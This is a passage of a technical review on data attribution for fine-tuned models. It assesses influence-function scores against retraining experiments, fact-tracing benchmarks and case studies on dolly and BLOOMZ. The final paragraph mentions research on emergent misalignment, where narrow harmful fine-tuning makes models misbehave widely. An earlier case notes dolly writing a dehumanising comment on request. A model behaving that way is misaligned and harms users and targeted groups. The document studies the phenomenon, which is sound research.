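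## Do the scores predict what happens when a model is retrained?

The only published tests of the two-stage formulas against retraining appear to be the ones in the paper that introduced them. Chen and colleagues used their classifier for the digits 0 to 3 and their bird-and-frog network. They fine-tuned the first on the other six digits and the second on the other eight classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For each pretraining image they tested, they

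1. computed its influence score for every test image of the fine-tuning task and added up the scores;
2. removed the image from the pretraining data and ran both stages again;
3. measured how much the test loss changed.

They then calculated Pearson's r, the linear correlation between the summed scores and the measured changes.

| Network | Pretrained layers | Steps run after removal (pretraining, fine-tuning) | r |
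|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and frogs | frozen | 6,000, 3,000 | 0.62 |
| Digits | frozen | 100, 100 | 0.47 |
| Birds and frogs | fine-tuned | 6,000, 1,000 | 0.40 |
| Digits, inverse Hessians replaced by identity matrices | frozen | 100, 100 | 0.17 |

The scores account for 38% of the variance in the measured changes when r is 0.62, and 16% when it is 0.40. Chen and colleagues call both correlations strong. They had expected values below the roughly 0.8 that Koh and Liang found for a single stage, because the gradients may not be zero at the end of training and because two models and two datasets are involved.

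The drop from 0.47 to 0.17 shows that curvature matters, but 0.17 is not the score a plain dot product of gradients would get. On a frozen network, the calculation subtracts the new head's readjustment from the direct gradient, and the head's inverse Hessian sets the size of that readjustment. In the earlier example with the pretraining number 5, the subtraction was $3 - 6 \times 0.75 = -1.5$. Replacing the inverse with an identity matrix makes it $3 - 6 \times 3 = -15$. The identity version can therefore do worse than a method that ignores the head, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

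Pearson's r stays the same if every score is multiplied by a positive constant. The 0.40 for the fully fine-tuned network would be identical without the leading $\alpha$ in the formula, so the test does not show whether the predicted changes are the right size. It also used only one proximity strength, 0.01 in the paper's convention. And because Chen and colleagues added up each image's scores over the whole test set, errors for individual queries could cancel. These experiments did not check the scores for single queries, which are what someone needs to find out why a model gave one particular answer.

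### What resuming from trained weights measures

When Chen and colleagues retrained a model without an image, they started from its existing weights (a warm start) rather than from random ones, according to their appendix. They ran only 100 steps per stage for the digit network because it had already converged. With batches of 512, that is about two passes through the images of the four pretraining digits.

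How far can the weights move in that time? Before the removal, the average gradient is zero. Afterwards, the remaining images push the weights away from where the missing image had held them. With plain gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$, $K$ steps move the weights along a direction of curvature $h$ by

$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K h}}{h}$$

times the removed image's gradient, where $N$ is the number of pretraining images. The full response would be $1/(Nh)$. If $\eta K = 1$, for example after 100 steps at a rate of 0.01, the weights complete 63% of the response where the curvature is 1, but only 1% where it is 0.01.

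The damping in the scores has a similar effect. For the digit network's pretraining stage, Chen and colleagues used damping that lowers the multiplier at a curvature of 0.01 from 100 to 0.99, and the warm start in this example lowers it to 0.995. They trained with Adam, so the numbers would not match this closely in their experiment. Still, the scores and the measurements may agree partly because both leave out the flat directions, where a change in the pretrained weights best survives fine-tuning.

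Bae and colleagues warn that if a network has not converged, the change in loss after resuming training also includes the effect of training for longer. This does not necessarily lower the correlation. If the resumed runs all use the same batches, the extra training adds nearly the same amount to every measured change, and adding a constant leaves r unchanged. But most of the measured change could then come from the extra training rather than the missing image.

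When fine-tuning updates all the weights, the second stage has to start from the new pretrained weights, presumably with the old head. If it resumed from the fine-tuned shared parameters, the change in pretraining would never reach the final model. Chen and colleagues ran this stage for 1,000 steps. If the original fine-tuning took longer, the test preserves too much of the change. For example, at an effective learning rate of 0.001 and a curvature of 1, 37% of a shift remains after 1,000 steps of gradient descent, but only 5% remains after 3,000.

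A warm start, which retrains from weights already trained on the image, is a reasonable way to check the calculus, since it can reveal a mistake in the chain rule or a solver that stopped too early. But it doesn't show what a network would have learned without the image, because the starting weights already contain whatever the image contributed, including any effect on which basin of the loss pretraining ended up in.

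### Cleaning the pretraining data

Chen and colleagues also tried using the scores to improve accuracy. When they removed the 10% of bird and frog images with the highest positive scores, those predicted to do the most harm, accuracy on the fine-tuning task rose from 58.15% to 58.36%. Removing a random 10% lowered it to 58.08%.

Accuracy moves in the predicted direction, but the gain is tiny. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a gain of 0.21 percentage points across all eight classes would be about 17 images out of 8,000. Chen and colleagues report a single accuracy for each case, and another random seed could easily change the result by that much.

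Chen and colleagues also looked at individual errors. For a 5 misclassified as a 6, the pretraining image with the highest score was a badly written 2. For a car misclassified as a cat, it was an unclear picture of a bird. They took this as evidence that poor pretraining images cause harm after fine-tuning. But an image that is hard for the network to classify has a large gradient, which tends to make its scores large for many queries, whether or not it caused the error.

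The paper found that scores are larger for similar tasks and smaller after more fine-tuning. These findings don't test whether scores predict the effects of retraining, because they only compare scores with other scores. Nobody retrained a network to see whether the actual effects changed in the same way.

The NeurIPS reviewers of Chen and colleagues' paper liked the problem more than the evidence. One called the experiments weak because they used simplified datasets and only a few selected sentences for the language task, and suggested trying the method on the known labelling errors in ImageNet. After reading the reply, this reviewer still considered the paper marginal. Another asked what to do with a harmful example once it is found, since deleting it might damage the model's performance on other tasks. A reviewer who had listed no weaknesses later agreed that the experiments were small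 by modern standards, but thought larger ones would have taken too much computation. The meta-reviewer also found the experiments limited and the method computationally demanding, but considered the problem new and interesting enough to justify the work.

The most damaging objection came from a reviewer who noted that bad pretraining images could be flagged by their loss, or by how uncertain the model is about them. The reviewer suspected that influence scores, with correlations of 0.4 to 0.6, might not beat such a simple rule. Computing a loss takes one forward pass and no Hessian. The published paper does not compare influence scores with either alternative, so it is unclear whether the cleaning experiment needed them.

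### Why a single example is hard to measure

Training from scratch without each image could answer the complaint about warm starts, but random variation between runs can hide the effect of removing one image. Suppose the loss on a query has a standard deviation of 0.05 across training runs, and removing one image changes the average loss by 0.0005. It would take 80,000 runs with the image and 80,000 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error.

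Random halves of the data are far easier to tell apart. If the dataset has 10,000 examples and each has an independent effect of plus or minus 0.0005, the average loss varies between random halves with a standard deviation of 0.025. Averaging 20 runs per half reduces the noise from 0.05 to 0.011. The remaining noise would still limit a method that predicted every effect perfectly to a correlation of about 0.91. When Bae and colleagues retrained more times on each subset, the linear datamodeling scores of the better methods rose, as expected if noise had been lowering them.

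When they removed only one example instead of half the data, the correlation dropped sharply for every attribution method they tried. It did not drop for linear models solved exactly, where training has no randomness. For those models, influence functions were best at predicting the effects of the smallest removals. The low scores for neural networks with one example removed are therefore at least partly due to the measurement.

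Even retraining estimates individual scores poorly if too few networks are trained. Bae and colleagues trained 512 networks, each on a random half of a dataset of small clothing pictures. For each training image, they compared the networks trained on it with the rest. The resulting scores had a linear datamodeling score of 0.11, compared with 0.30 for influence functions computed from a single trained network and 0.46 for SOURCE.

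Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, directly measured how changing one text affects language model pretraining. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2 with 124 million weights from scratch, using eight seeds and four conditions. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 texts in a batch with a text containing a chosen passage of 194 tokens. Everything else was bit-for-bit identical between runs with the same seed, so shuffling and initialization added no noise when comparing them.

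Fifty steps after seeing a passage, models predicted it better than models that had seen a different one in its place. The gap was about 0.04 nats of loss and appeared for all eight seeds. At the end of training, the gaps for the two passages were 0.0095 and −0.0093, neither distinguishable from zero. The experiment could have detected gaps of 0.025 and 0.079, respectively. These conditions favoured finding an effect, because the query was the passage itself and there was no fine-tuning, which would have added more steps in which to forget it.

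By the end, the early change had moved the weights 44% as far as a change of seed would. But along the straight line between the altered and unaltered networks, the loss rose only 3% as much as it does between networks with different seeds. So the change did not send pretraining to another basin, which is mildly reassuring for the formulas. It also means that a large shift in the weights can have almost no effect on what the model does.

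In this experiment the effect of an early passage had faded. A score that uses only the weights at the end of pretraining can't reflect this, because it is the same whether the model saw a document at step 200 or near the end. SOURCE can take timing into account, but only as finely as it divides training into segments.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) continued pretraining from a checkpoint with altered data and found that changing 0.001% of the tokens generally had no measurable effect on behaviour. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, 0.001% is ten million tokens, far more than one document. The main experiments changed about 1% of the tokens, and at 5% the changes began to raise the loss on ordinary text.

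Deng and colleagues' single-update removals avoid the noise in much the same way as Speck and Shepard's experiment. Deng and colleagues' results suggest that the effects of removing pretraining data are hard to predict, even with methods that follow every training step. For a small convolutional network trained on digits, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.79 at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ but only 0.09 at $10^{-3}$. Speck and Shepard's peak learning rate was $6\times10^{-4}$, which is ordinary for a model the size of theirs.

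### SOURCE on two training stages

The best test so far of scores for first-stage data uses subsets and retrains the model in both stages. Bae and colleagues trained image classifiers on one kind of picture and then on another. They scored the first-stage training images, using test images of the second kind as queries.

| | RotatedMNIST | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees | cartoons, photos and sketches |
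| Second stage | digits rotated by 30 degrees | art paintings |
| Network | three layers, trained from scratch | ResNet-50, already pretrained |
| Passes through the data | 20, then 10 | 30, then 10 |

For each task, Bae and colleagues drew 100 random halves of the data and trained 20 networks on each, 2,000 in total. SOURCE treated the two stages as two segments. Influence functions and a related method called TRAK cannot separate stages, so for these methods they pooled the two datasets into one.

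SOURCE had the higher linear datamodeling scores on both tasks. Its scores from a single training run usually beat the competing methods' scores averaged over ten runs.

They also tested the methods on 100 correctly classified test images from the rotated digits. For each one, they removed the training images that a method ranked as most helpful, retrained the network three times and checked whether it now got the test image wrong. Removing the images ranked highest by SOURCE caused more mistakes than removing the same number ranked highest by the other methods. SOURCE's lead was larger than on tasks with only one stage.

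This is good evidence that treating the stages separately helps, but weaker evidence for SOURCE's way of connecting them, because the pooled methods assume that the final weights are optimal for both datasets, which is clearly false after the second stage. A fairer comparison would be with a method that also follows the effect through two stages but uses a different initialization Jacobian.

RotatedMNIST is also a more informative test of that connection than PACS. PACS has about 2,000 art paintings, so ten passes in batches of 128 take roughly 160 steps, and the effective learning rate was 0.001. According to SOURCE, 85% of a shift along a direction of curvature 1 survives such a short second stage, and assuming that all of it survives would work nearly as well except in steep directions. The digit network's effective rate was 1, a thousand times higher, so its second stage could erase much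 more of the shift.

Neither task looks much like fine-tuning a language model. The classes stay the same in both stages, and the network keeps its output layer. For PACS, what Bae and colleagues call the first stage already fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, and they did not score the images used to pretrain it.

### The comparison nobody has made

Running the proximity formula on the same tasks would be a natural test. Bao and colleagues wanted to compare it with SOURCE, but no implementation of SOURCE was available in 2025. They tested whether their two-stage scores retrieve sentences that state a fact, but did not test the scores against retraining.

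That obstacle no longer exists, because the Bergson library, which Quirke and colleagues described in a June 2026 paper, includes SOURCE, and Bao and colleagues have published their own code. No direct comparison of the two methods appears to have been published since.

Comparing the two methods would not take much work. Both can use the same compact EK-FAC summaries of the curvature, and they differ in the second stage only in whether they multiply a shift by $e^{-\eta K h}$ or by $\alpha/(h + \alpha)$. Most of the compute goes into retraining the 2,000 networks, and the same set can be used to test any number of methods. It would make sense to include the proximity formula at several values of $\alpha$, including $1/(\eta K)$, as well as the shortcut that assumes every shift survives. If all of them scored about the same, the choice of Jacobian would matter little in practice. If the shortcut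 did much worse, that would be the first solid evidence that modelling the second stage is worth the trouble.

### Newer retraining tests

Recent methods predict the results of retraining far better than those available to Chen and colleagues, but mostly for final-stage data. Quirke and colleagues ran 400 fine-tunings of GPT-2 on random subsets of Wikipedia text, and MAGIC reached a linear datamodeling score of 0.983.

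Quirke and colleagues also tested MAGIC on a model with 7 billion weights whose developers had filtered dangerous biology out of its pretraining data. They fine-tuned the model on 130 million tokens, most of them related to biosecurity, and used MAGIC to find the tokens that had improved its score on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing a random 10%. They again did not score the pretraining documents, so this result applies only to the fine-tuning tokens.

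The exact scores in *MathaMAGICal* were reliable over short windows of training but not over a full run. The reliability of a dot product of gradients at one checkpoint was near zero even in the short windows. So the exact scores' poor result over the full run doesn't justify replacing them with a single-checkpoint method that needs less compute.

There is also a way to get two-stage scores from retraining alone. *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (2022) describes pretraining many models on random subsets of the source data, fine-tuning each on the target task and recording how well it does on each target example $t$. A linear model then predicts that performance from the subset $S$:

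$$f(t; S) \approx w^\top \mathbf{1}_S.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_S$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which source data were in the subset, and each entry of $w$ is an estimated influence. The method needs no Hessian, no assumption about basins and no $\alpha$. It does need many pretraining runs, so the paper mainly estimates the influence of whole classes of source images. A class has a much larger effect than one image, so fewer runs can detect it.

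These models would be a good test of the gradient-based formulas. One could add up the two-stage scores of all the images in a class and compare the sum with the class's estimated influence, though nobody seems to have tried this.

Full pretraining runs are usually impractical for language models, so *Rewriting History* (2025) proposes going back to a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining, editing the batches that came after it and repeating training from there. Unlike a warm start, this begins before the model has seen the chosen documents in those batches, so the new model never learns from them if they appeared only there. To test a two-stage score, one would continue to the end of pretraining and then fine-tune as before. Documents from the last few percent of pretraining would take the least compute to test, but they are also likely to have the largest remaining effects, so good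 results for them might not hold for earlier documents.

Attribution can also be tested on synthetic data, whose origin is known exactly. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studies models for tabular data, pretrained on generated tasks, and tests attribution by removing sets of tasks and retraining. The paper keeps a task's known origin separate from the effect of removing it, since knowing where data came from does not show what the model would have done without it.

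### Should prediction be the standard at all?

So far we have assumed that a good score predicts a counterfactual. Ilyas and Engstrom define attribution this way, as a function that predicts a model's output from the choice of training data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that attribution should instead be judged by whether it helps developers decide what to train on next.

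They point out that even a perfectly accurate ranking of past influence could be a poor guide to the next training run. Data that helped a model form an ability may add little once the model has it, and other data may become useful only after the model has learned the prerequisites. Instead, they want a property of the data that explains the ranking and that developers can test on a new corpus.

Coalson and colleagues (2025) used influence scores to make a small language model less toxic. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33% but noticeably damaged the model's general language ability. Many high-scoring documents were harmless apart from a few words, so scores for whole documents identified roughly the right material but were too coarse to act on. When Coalson and colleagues instead penalised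 small clusters of tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

Matlin and colleagues say their position fails if selection rules derived from attribution do not beat simpler ones with the same total resources, counting the computation spent on attribution. The simpler rules include filtering by perplexity (how surprising a text is to a model) or by a trained classifier. The NeurIPS reviewer asked Chen and colleagues for a similar comparison six years earlier, and Chen and colleagues' result of 0.21 points would not pass this test. Matlin and colleagues also want every change to the data checked for side effects on other abilities, which another reviewer had worried about.

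This seems the right test for a developer choosing data, and a method could pass it without predicting retraining very accurately, because a rough score that picks out the right kind of document is enough. But a publisher who wants payment for its articles, or an investigator asking why a deployed model gave dangerous advice, has a question about a model that already exists. A useful selection rule is not enough for them, because they need to know what the model would have done without the data. The only direct check is to retrain without it.

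## What do the scores find in language models?

Nobody can retrain a large language model for every document, so researchers mostly judge these scores by reading the texts that rank highest. Chen and colleagues did this first, using a frozen ELMo encoder pretrained on 30 million sentences of news. They trained a small classifier on top of it to predict sentiment, using a dataset of 16,654 tweets about a Republican primary debate. For each of three test tweets, they scored 1,000 random pretraining sentences and printed the ones with the largest and smallest absolute scores.

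| Subject of the tweet | Sentence with the largest score | Score | Sentence with the smallest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeb Bush's claim to have cut Florida's taxes | Gordon Brown wants to hand over security control in five provinces | 0.0841 | A "red shirt" has a wound, probably from a rubber bullet |
| Creating jobs as a moral purpose | New US figures on durable goods and consumer sentiment are due | 0.0070 | Why readers buy print publications |
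| Superman's home planet and climate change | A group runs mobile courts in the Fata areas | 0.0102 | Terror attacks in Iraq might have swayed a village |

The second match makes some sense, because both texts are about the economy. It is hard to see what Gordon Brown and five provinces have to do with taxes in Florida. Both texts name a politician and a policy, but so do many other news sentences.

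The three largest scores are all positive, which means that more weight on these sentences should raise the loss. The Brown sentence supposedly made the classifier slightly worse on the Bush tweet. This makes the link between them even harder to judge, because it is unclear what a harmful sentence for this tweet would look like. The sample was also tiny, at 1,000 random sentences. About 30,000 sentences in the full corpus would probably score higher than the best of them.

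Sentiment may be a poor test of the scores. The classifier relies on general features of English that ELMo learned from millions of sentences, so there may be no single sentence that a reader would recognise as the source. When a model states a fact, a reader at least knows what a source should look like.

### Looking for the source of a fact

Bao and colleagues built a test of this kind for BLOOMZ-560m, a small language model made by fine-tuning BLOOM-560m to follow instructions. They took facts from LAMA, a collection of simple facts for testing language models, and turned them into questions, so "X was born in" became "Where was X born?" The sentences to search came from T-REx, a dataset that matches facts to the encyclopedia summaries that state them. Given a question and its correct answer, each attribution method should rank the sentences that state the fact above the rest.

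To save computation, the methods ranked only a few hundred candidates per question:

- the sentences that state the fact;
- the 100 best matches from BM25, the word-matching method;
- 100 random sentences that share the question's answer;
- 100 other random sentences.

Bao and colleagues ran three trials with 200 questions each and measured the results in two ways. If $r_q$ is the rank of the first correct sentence for question $q$, the mean reciprocal rank over $Q$ questions is

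$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\frac{1}{r_q}.$$

Recall@10, as usually defined for this task, is the share of questions with a correct sentence among the top ten. If the first correct sentence ranks 1st, 4th and 20th for three questions, the MRR is $(1 + 0.25 + 0.05)/3 = 0.43$ and Recall@10 is two thirds.

BLOOMZ keeps BLOOM's output layer, so Bao and colleagues could also compute the single-stage score on the fine-tuned model as a baseline. The other baselines were BM25, the dot product of the query's gradient with the sentence's pretraining gradient, and the similarity of the two models' internal representations. With damping of $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-8}$, the two-stage score beat all four baselines on both measures, although even the best results were far from perfect. With damping of $10^{-4}$, the three gradient methods gave similar results.

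Heavy damping has to bring them together. Once $\lambda$ is much larger than the curvatures, adding it makes them all look nearly equal, and

$$(G_{ft} + \lambda I)^{-1}(G_{pt} + \lambda I)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda^2}\,I.$$

The two-stage score is then the plain dot product times a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose two directions have curvatures of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-7}$. With damping of $10^{-8}$, a single inverse gives the flatter direction 91 times as much weight as the steeper one. With damping of $10^{-4}$, it gives the flatter direction only 1.1 times as much.

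The single-stage score also reduces to a dot product, but it uses the sentence's gradient at the fine-tuned weights instead of the pretrained ones. Its similar result therefore suggests that fine-tuning did not change these gradients enough to affect retrieval much. This is plausible because BLOOMZ's weights are so close to BLOOM's.

The low-damping results are good evidence that curvature helps to find facts, but weaker evidence that the two-stage chain rule is responsible. The single-stage score uses only the fine-tuning curvature, and the two-stage score adds the pretraining curvature. Bao and colleagues did not test the pretraining curvature alone, which is roughly what Ruis and colleagues used, and it might have done as well as the two-stage score.

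The settings that retrieve facts best may not describe fine-tuning accurately. Bao and colleagues keep the proximity strength $\alpha$ at or below the fine-tuning damping, so their best results assume an $\alpha$ of at most $10^{-6}$. Under the formula, fine-tuning then erases almost all of any shift along directions whose curvature is well above $10^{-6}$. This could be true of BLOOMZ, but a good retrieval score doesn't show that it is.

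### What a few hundred candidates hide

The short candidate lists unfairly favour influence scores over BM25. Each list always includes BM25's 100 best matches, so it contains the same wrong sentences that BM25 would rank highest in a search of the full set. But the list omits most of the sentences that an influence score would wrongly rank near the top, so those errors don't count against it.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) reports that TRAK, another gradient-based method, had a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.401 when tested with 300 wrong candidates per fact, but 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million T-REx sentences. A score can fall this far even if the method ranks the correct sentence above the same share of wrong ones in both tests. If that share is 99%, the correct sentence comes about fourth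 among 300 candidates and about 196,000th among 19.6 million.

TRAK had particular weaknesses, such as lacking the normalisation that stops long passages with large gradients from dominating. Bao and colleagues' score might not perform as badly, but their result does not show that it would beat BM25 in a search of a real corpus.

T-REx also stands in for the pretraining data. Bao and colleagues checked that BLOOM's English Wikipedia data covered 96.81% of the answers in their test set and 77.94% of all its entities. This is only weak evidence that the data stated the facts being tested, because a corpus can mention Paris thousands of times without stating that a particular person was born there. The score can be computed for a sentence the model never saw, but it then estimates the effect of adding the sentence, not an influence the sentence already had.

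Another problem is that the correct answer was among BLOOMZ's three most likely answers for only 45.85% of the questions in LAMA. Bao and colleagues score the sentences by their influence on the correct answer, whether or not the model would give it. For many questions, the test therefore involves tracing the source of a fact the model may never have learned.

BLOOM had the correct answer in its top three for only 5.08% of the questions. But it did about as well as BLOOMZ at filling in a word missing from a sentence in an encyclopedia summary, scoring 25.48% to BLOOMZ's 26.27%. Fine-tuning seems to have taught BLOOMZ how to answer questions and added few facts, so pretraining is the right place to look for the source of the facts in its answers.

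### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

The benchmark counts a sentence as correct if it states the fact. An influence score is supposed to find sentences that changed the model's output, and these may be different sentences.

Chang and colleagues measured both properties on a language model with 8 billion weights that they had pretrained on 160 billion tokens of web text. They used 5,415 facts and their own influence method, TrackStar, which compresses and normalises the gradients and corrects them for curvature. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved sentence and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They averaged the increase over the top ten sentences for each fact.

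| How the sentences were chosen | MRR | Recall@10 | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | 0.41% |
| Text embeddings (Gecko) | 0.620 | 0.794 | 0.31% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | 0.90% |
| T-REx's own labels for sentences that state the fact | – | – | 0.52% |

The two search methods were much better than TrackStar at finding sentences that state the fact, but TrackStar's sentences raised the answer's probability more than twice as much as BM25's. They also raised it more than the sentences that T-REx labels as stating the fact. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern when they searched the model's actual pretraining data, 365 million web passages. BM25 had an MRR of 0.687 and TrackStar 0.338, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability by 2.11% and BM25's by 0.83%.

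The extra training step somewhat favours TrackStar, because a small step of gradient descent changes the query's loss by roughly the dot product of the two gradients, which is close to what TrackStar computes. The step also measures what the finished model can still learn from a sentence, which may differ from what it learned during pretraining. A model that already knows a fact learns little from another sentence stating it. Consistent with this, training on the labelled sentences raised the answer's probability by 1.10% for facts the model had got wrong, but by only 0.32% for facts it had already got right.

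Many of the influential passages supported the answer indirectly. For a question about whom Disneyland is named after, TrackStar's top passage was about Gerlaw City, which is also named after a person, Robert Gerlaw. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Other passages only made the answer more familiar, and 62% of all top-ten passages contained at least part of it. A few were clearly irrelevant, such as a podcast about comics for a question about Cadillac.

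With larger models and longer training, TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often, which narrowed the gap. Chang and colleagues think better models rely more on passages that state the fact. If so, a benchmark like Bao and colleagues' would test influence better on a large model than on one with 560 million weights.

Chang and colleagues' work suggests another reason why a second curvature matrix might help retrieval. They mixed a matrix computed from the queries into the one from the training data, which gives less weight to whatever the queries have in common, such as the wording of the question. This raised the MRR from 0.295 to 0.365 in a model with no fine-tuning stage. Bao and colleagues compute their fine-tuning curvature from instruction prompts, so it may help partly in the same way, by giving less weight to the question format.

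### Removing the sentences that state the fact

Sindlinger and colleagues later tested the same distinction by retraining. They trained one GPT-2-type model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. If one of the two was rare enough, they also removed the sentences that mentioned it without the other. Accuracy on 3,221 facts with enough support in the corpus fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%.

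The first model's accuracy of 20.5% corresponds to about 660 facts. The second model failed on 261 of these, so the removed sentences mattered for roughly 40% of the facts the first model had learned. For the rest, indirect evidence or sentences that the filter had missed were apparently enough. Because overall accuracy fell only slightly, the second model must also have gained about 160 facts. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the loss of wrong alternatives. For example, without Warsaw in the data, the model can correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

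Sindlinger and colleagues then computed influence scores for the facts that only the first model had learned, where the removed sentences should matter most. But with K-FAC curvature, only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, and 66% mentioned just one. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as a place name with a date. They attribute these fragments to normalisation, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

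The scores worked better for some kinds of grammar than others. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring examples contained the same construction. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the largest model reached at most 30%, although simple word matching found them every time.

This experiment shows that sentences stating a fact can be necessary for learning it and still not rank at the top. It doesn't show that the single-name sentences were the cause, since nobody retrained the model with only the top-ranked ones removed. The models were small, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one pair for each setting, so chance may explain why one model in a pair knew some facts that the other didn't.

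### Two answers from dolly-v2-3b

In their case studies, Bao and colleagues apply the two-stage score to a fine-tuned model's own answers. The model is dolly-v2-3b, which its developers made by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8b on about 15,000 instructions. Asked where fortune cookies originated, it answered China. Of the Wikipedia articles, the one on fortune cookies had the highest score. It points out that the cookies are not a tradition in China and probably go back to Japanese immigrants to the United States, and it describes a very similar cookie made in Kyoto in the 19th century.

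An article that contradicts a model's answer could still have caused it, because pretraining teaches the model to predict words and does not check whether the resulting claims are true. The article mentions fortune cookies, Chinese restaurants and China close together, and even the phrase "not a tradition in China" could strengthen the link between the cookie and the country.

However, there is a simpler explanation for the ranking. Bao and colleagues first picked the texts most similar to the question, and the article on fortune cookies is an obvious match. They also give $10^{-4}$ as their standard fine-tuning damping, and the BLOOMZ results hardly depended on curvature at that level. If they used it here too, the article's top rank may reflect little more than similar gradients.

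Subtracting the article's influence on the answer "Japan" from its influence on "China" would help to tell these explanations apart. Sindlinger and colleagues use this kind of contrast to cancel whatever two versions of a sentence share. Both scores would be high and the difference small if the article mainly made the model better at talking about fortune cookies, but the difference would clearly favour China if the article pushed the model towards the wrong country.

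Bao and colleagues suggest using such results to check whether an answer rests on reliable sources. In this case, a user who read the article would discover the mistake, but one who saw only that the top source was a relevant and accurate article might trust the answer too much.

Chang and colleagues studied wrong answers more systematically. TrackStar found a passage supporting the model's answer for 28.5% of the 1,592 questions their largest model got wrong. Often the answer was not really wrong. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the dataset expected a comedian. Most of the passages for wrong answers matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from loose associations. The fortune cookie answer may be such a guess.

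Whether an article that contradicts a model's answer is a correct result depends on what attribution means. In *DataDignity* (2026), a benchmark built on invented encyclopedia articles, a method has to find the documents that support the model's response. Misleading "anti-documents" always count as wrong, even though the model may have trained on them, so a contradicting article would be wrong too. For an influence function, the same article is a correct result if removing it from the training data would have changed the answer.

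In the second case, Bao and colleagues asked dolly to write a toxic comment about Asians, and it produced a dehumanising one. The pretraining text with the highest score was a joke entry in the style of an online slang dictionary, stereotyping Asians through remarks about Chinese food. It shares the comment's subject and mocking tone, but contains nothing like its language. The comment also depended on dolly's tendency to follow instructions, which fine-tuning had strengthened, so this one loosely similar text cannot explain where the hostility came from.

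### Few applications so far

Published uses of these scores on fine-tuned language models are rare. The largest is still the 2024 study by Ruis and colleagues, which assumed that fine-tuning preserves every change in the pretrained weights. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the study's 500 top-ranked documents included documents supporting a factual answer in only 30% to 55% of cases. Ruis and colleagues checked their curvature method by removing the fine-tuning documents it selected and retraining. This had a larger effect than removing those selected by a gradient dot product, but the check does not cover the pretraining documents that the study is about.

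No later study appears to have used Bao and colleagues' formula to answer a new question about a model. One reason is probably that the method needs access to the pretraining data, the pretrained weights, the fine-tuning data and the fine-tuned weights. Bao and colleagues chose dolly partly because all four were available, but parts of the pretraining data had been taken offline because of copyright problems, so they had to use a copy without those parts.

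Researchers have therefore tried other ways to connect pretraining data to behaviour after fine-tuning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) studies why fine-tuning on narrow, harmful data can make a model misbehave much more widely. Because the models' pretraining data are not public, it searches an open corpus that is probably similar for documents that strongly activate the internal features behind this behaviour. This can show what kind of text may have shaped the features, but not whether a particular document did. The direct test would be to add or remove such documents during pretraining, which was beyond the project's computing budget.
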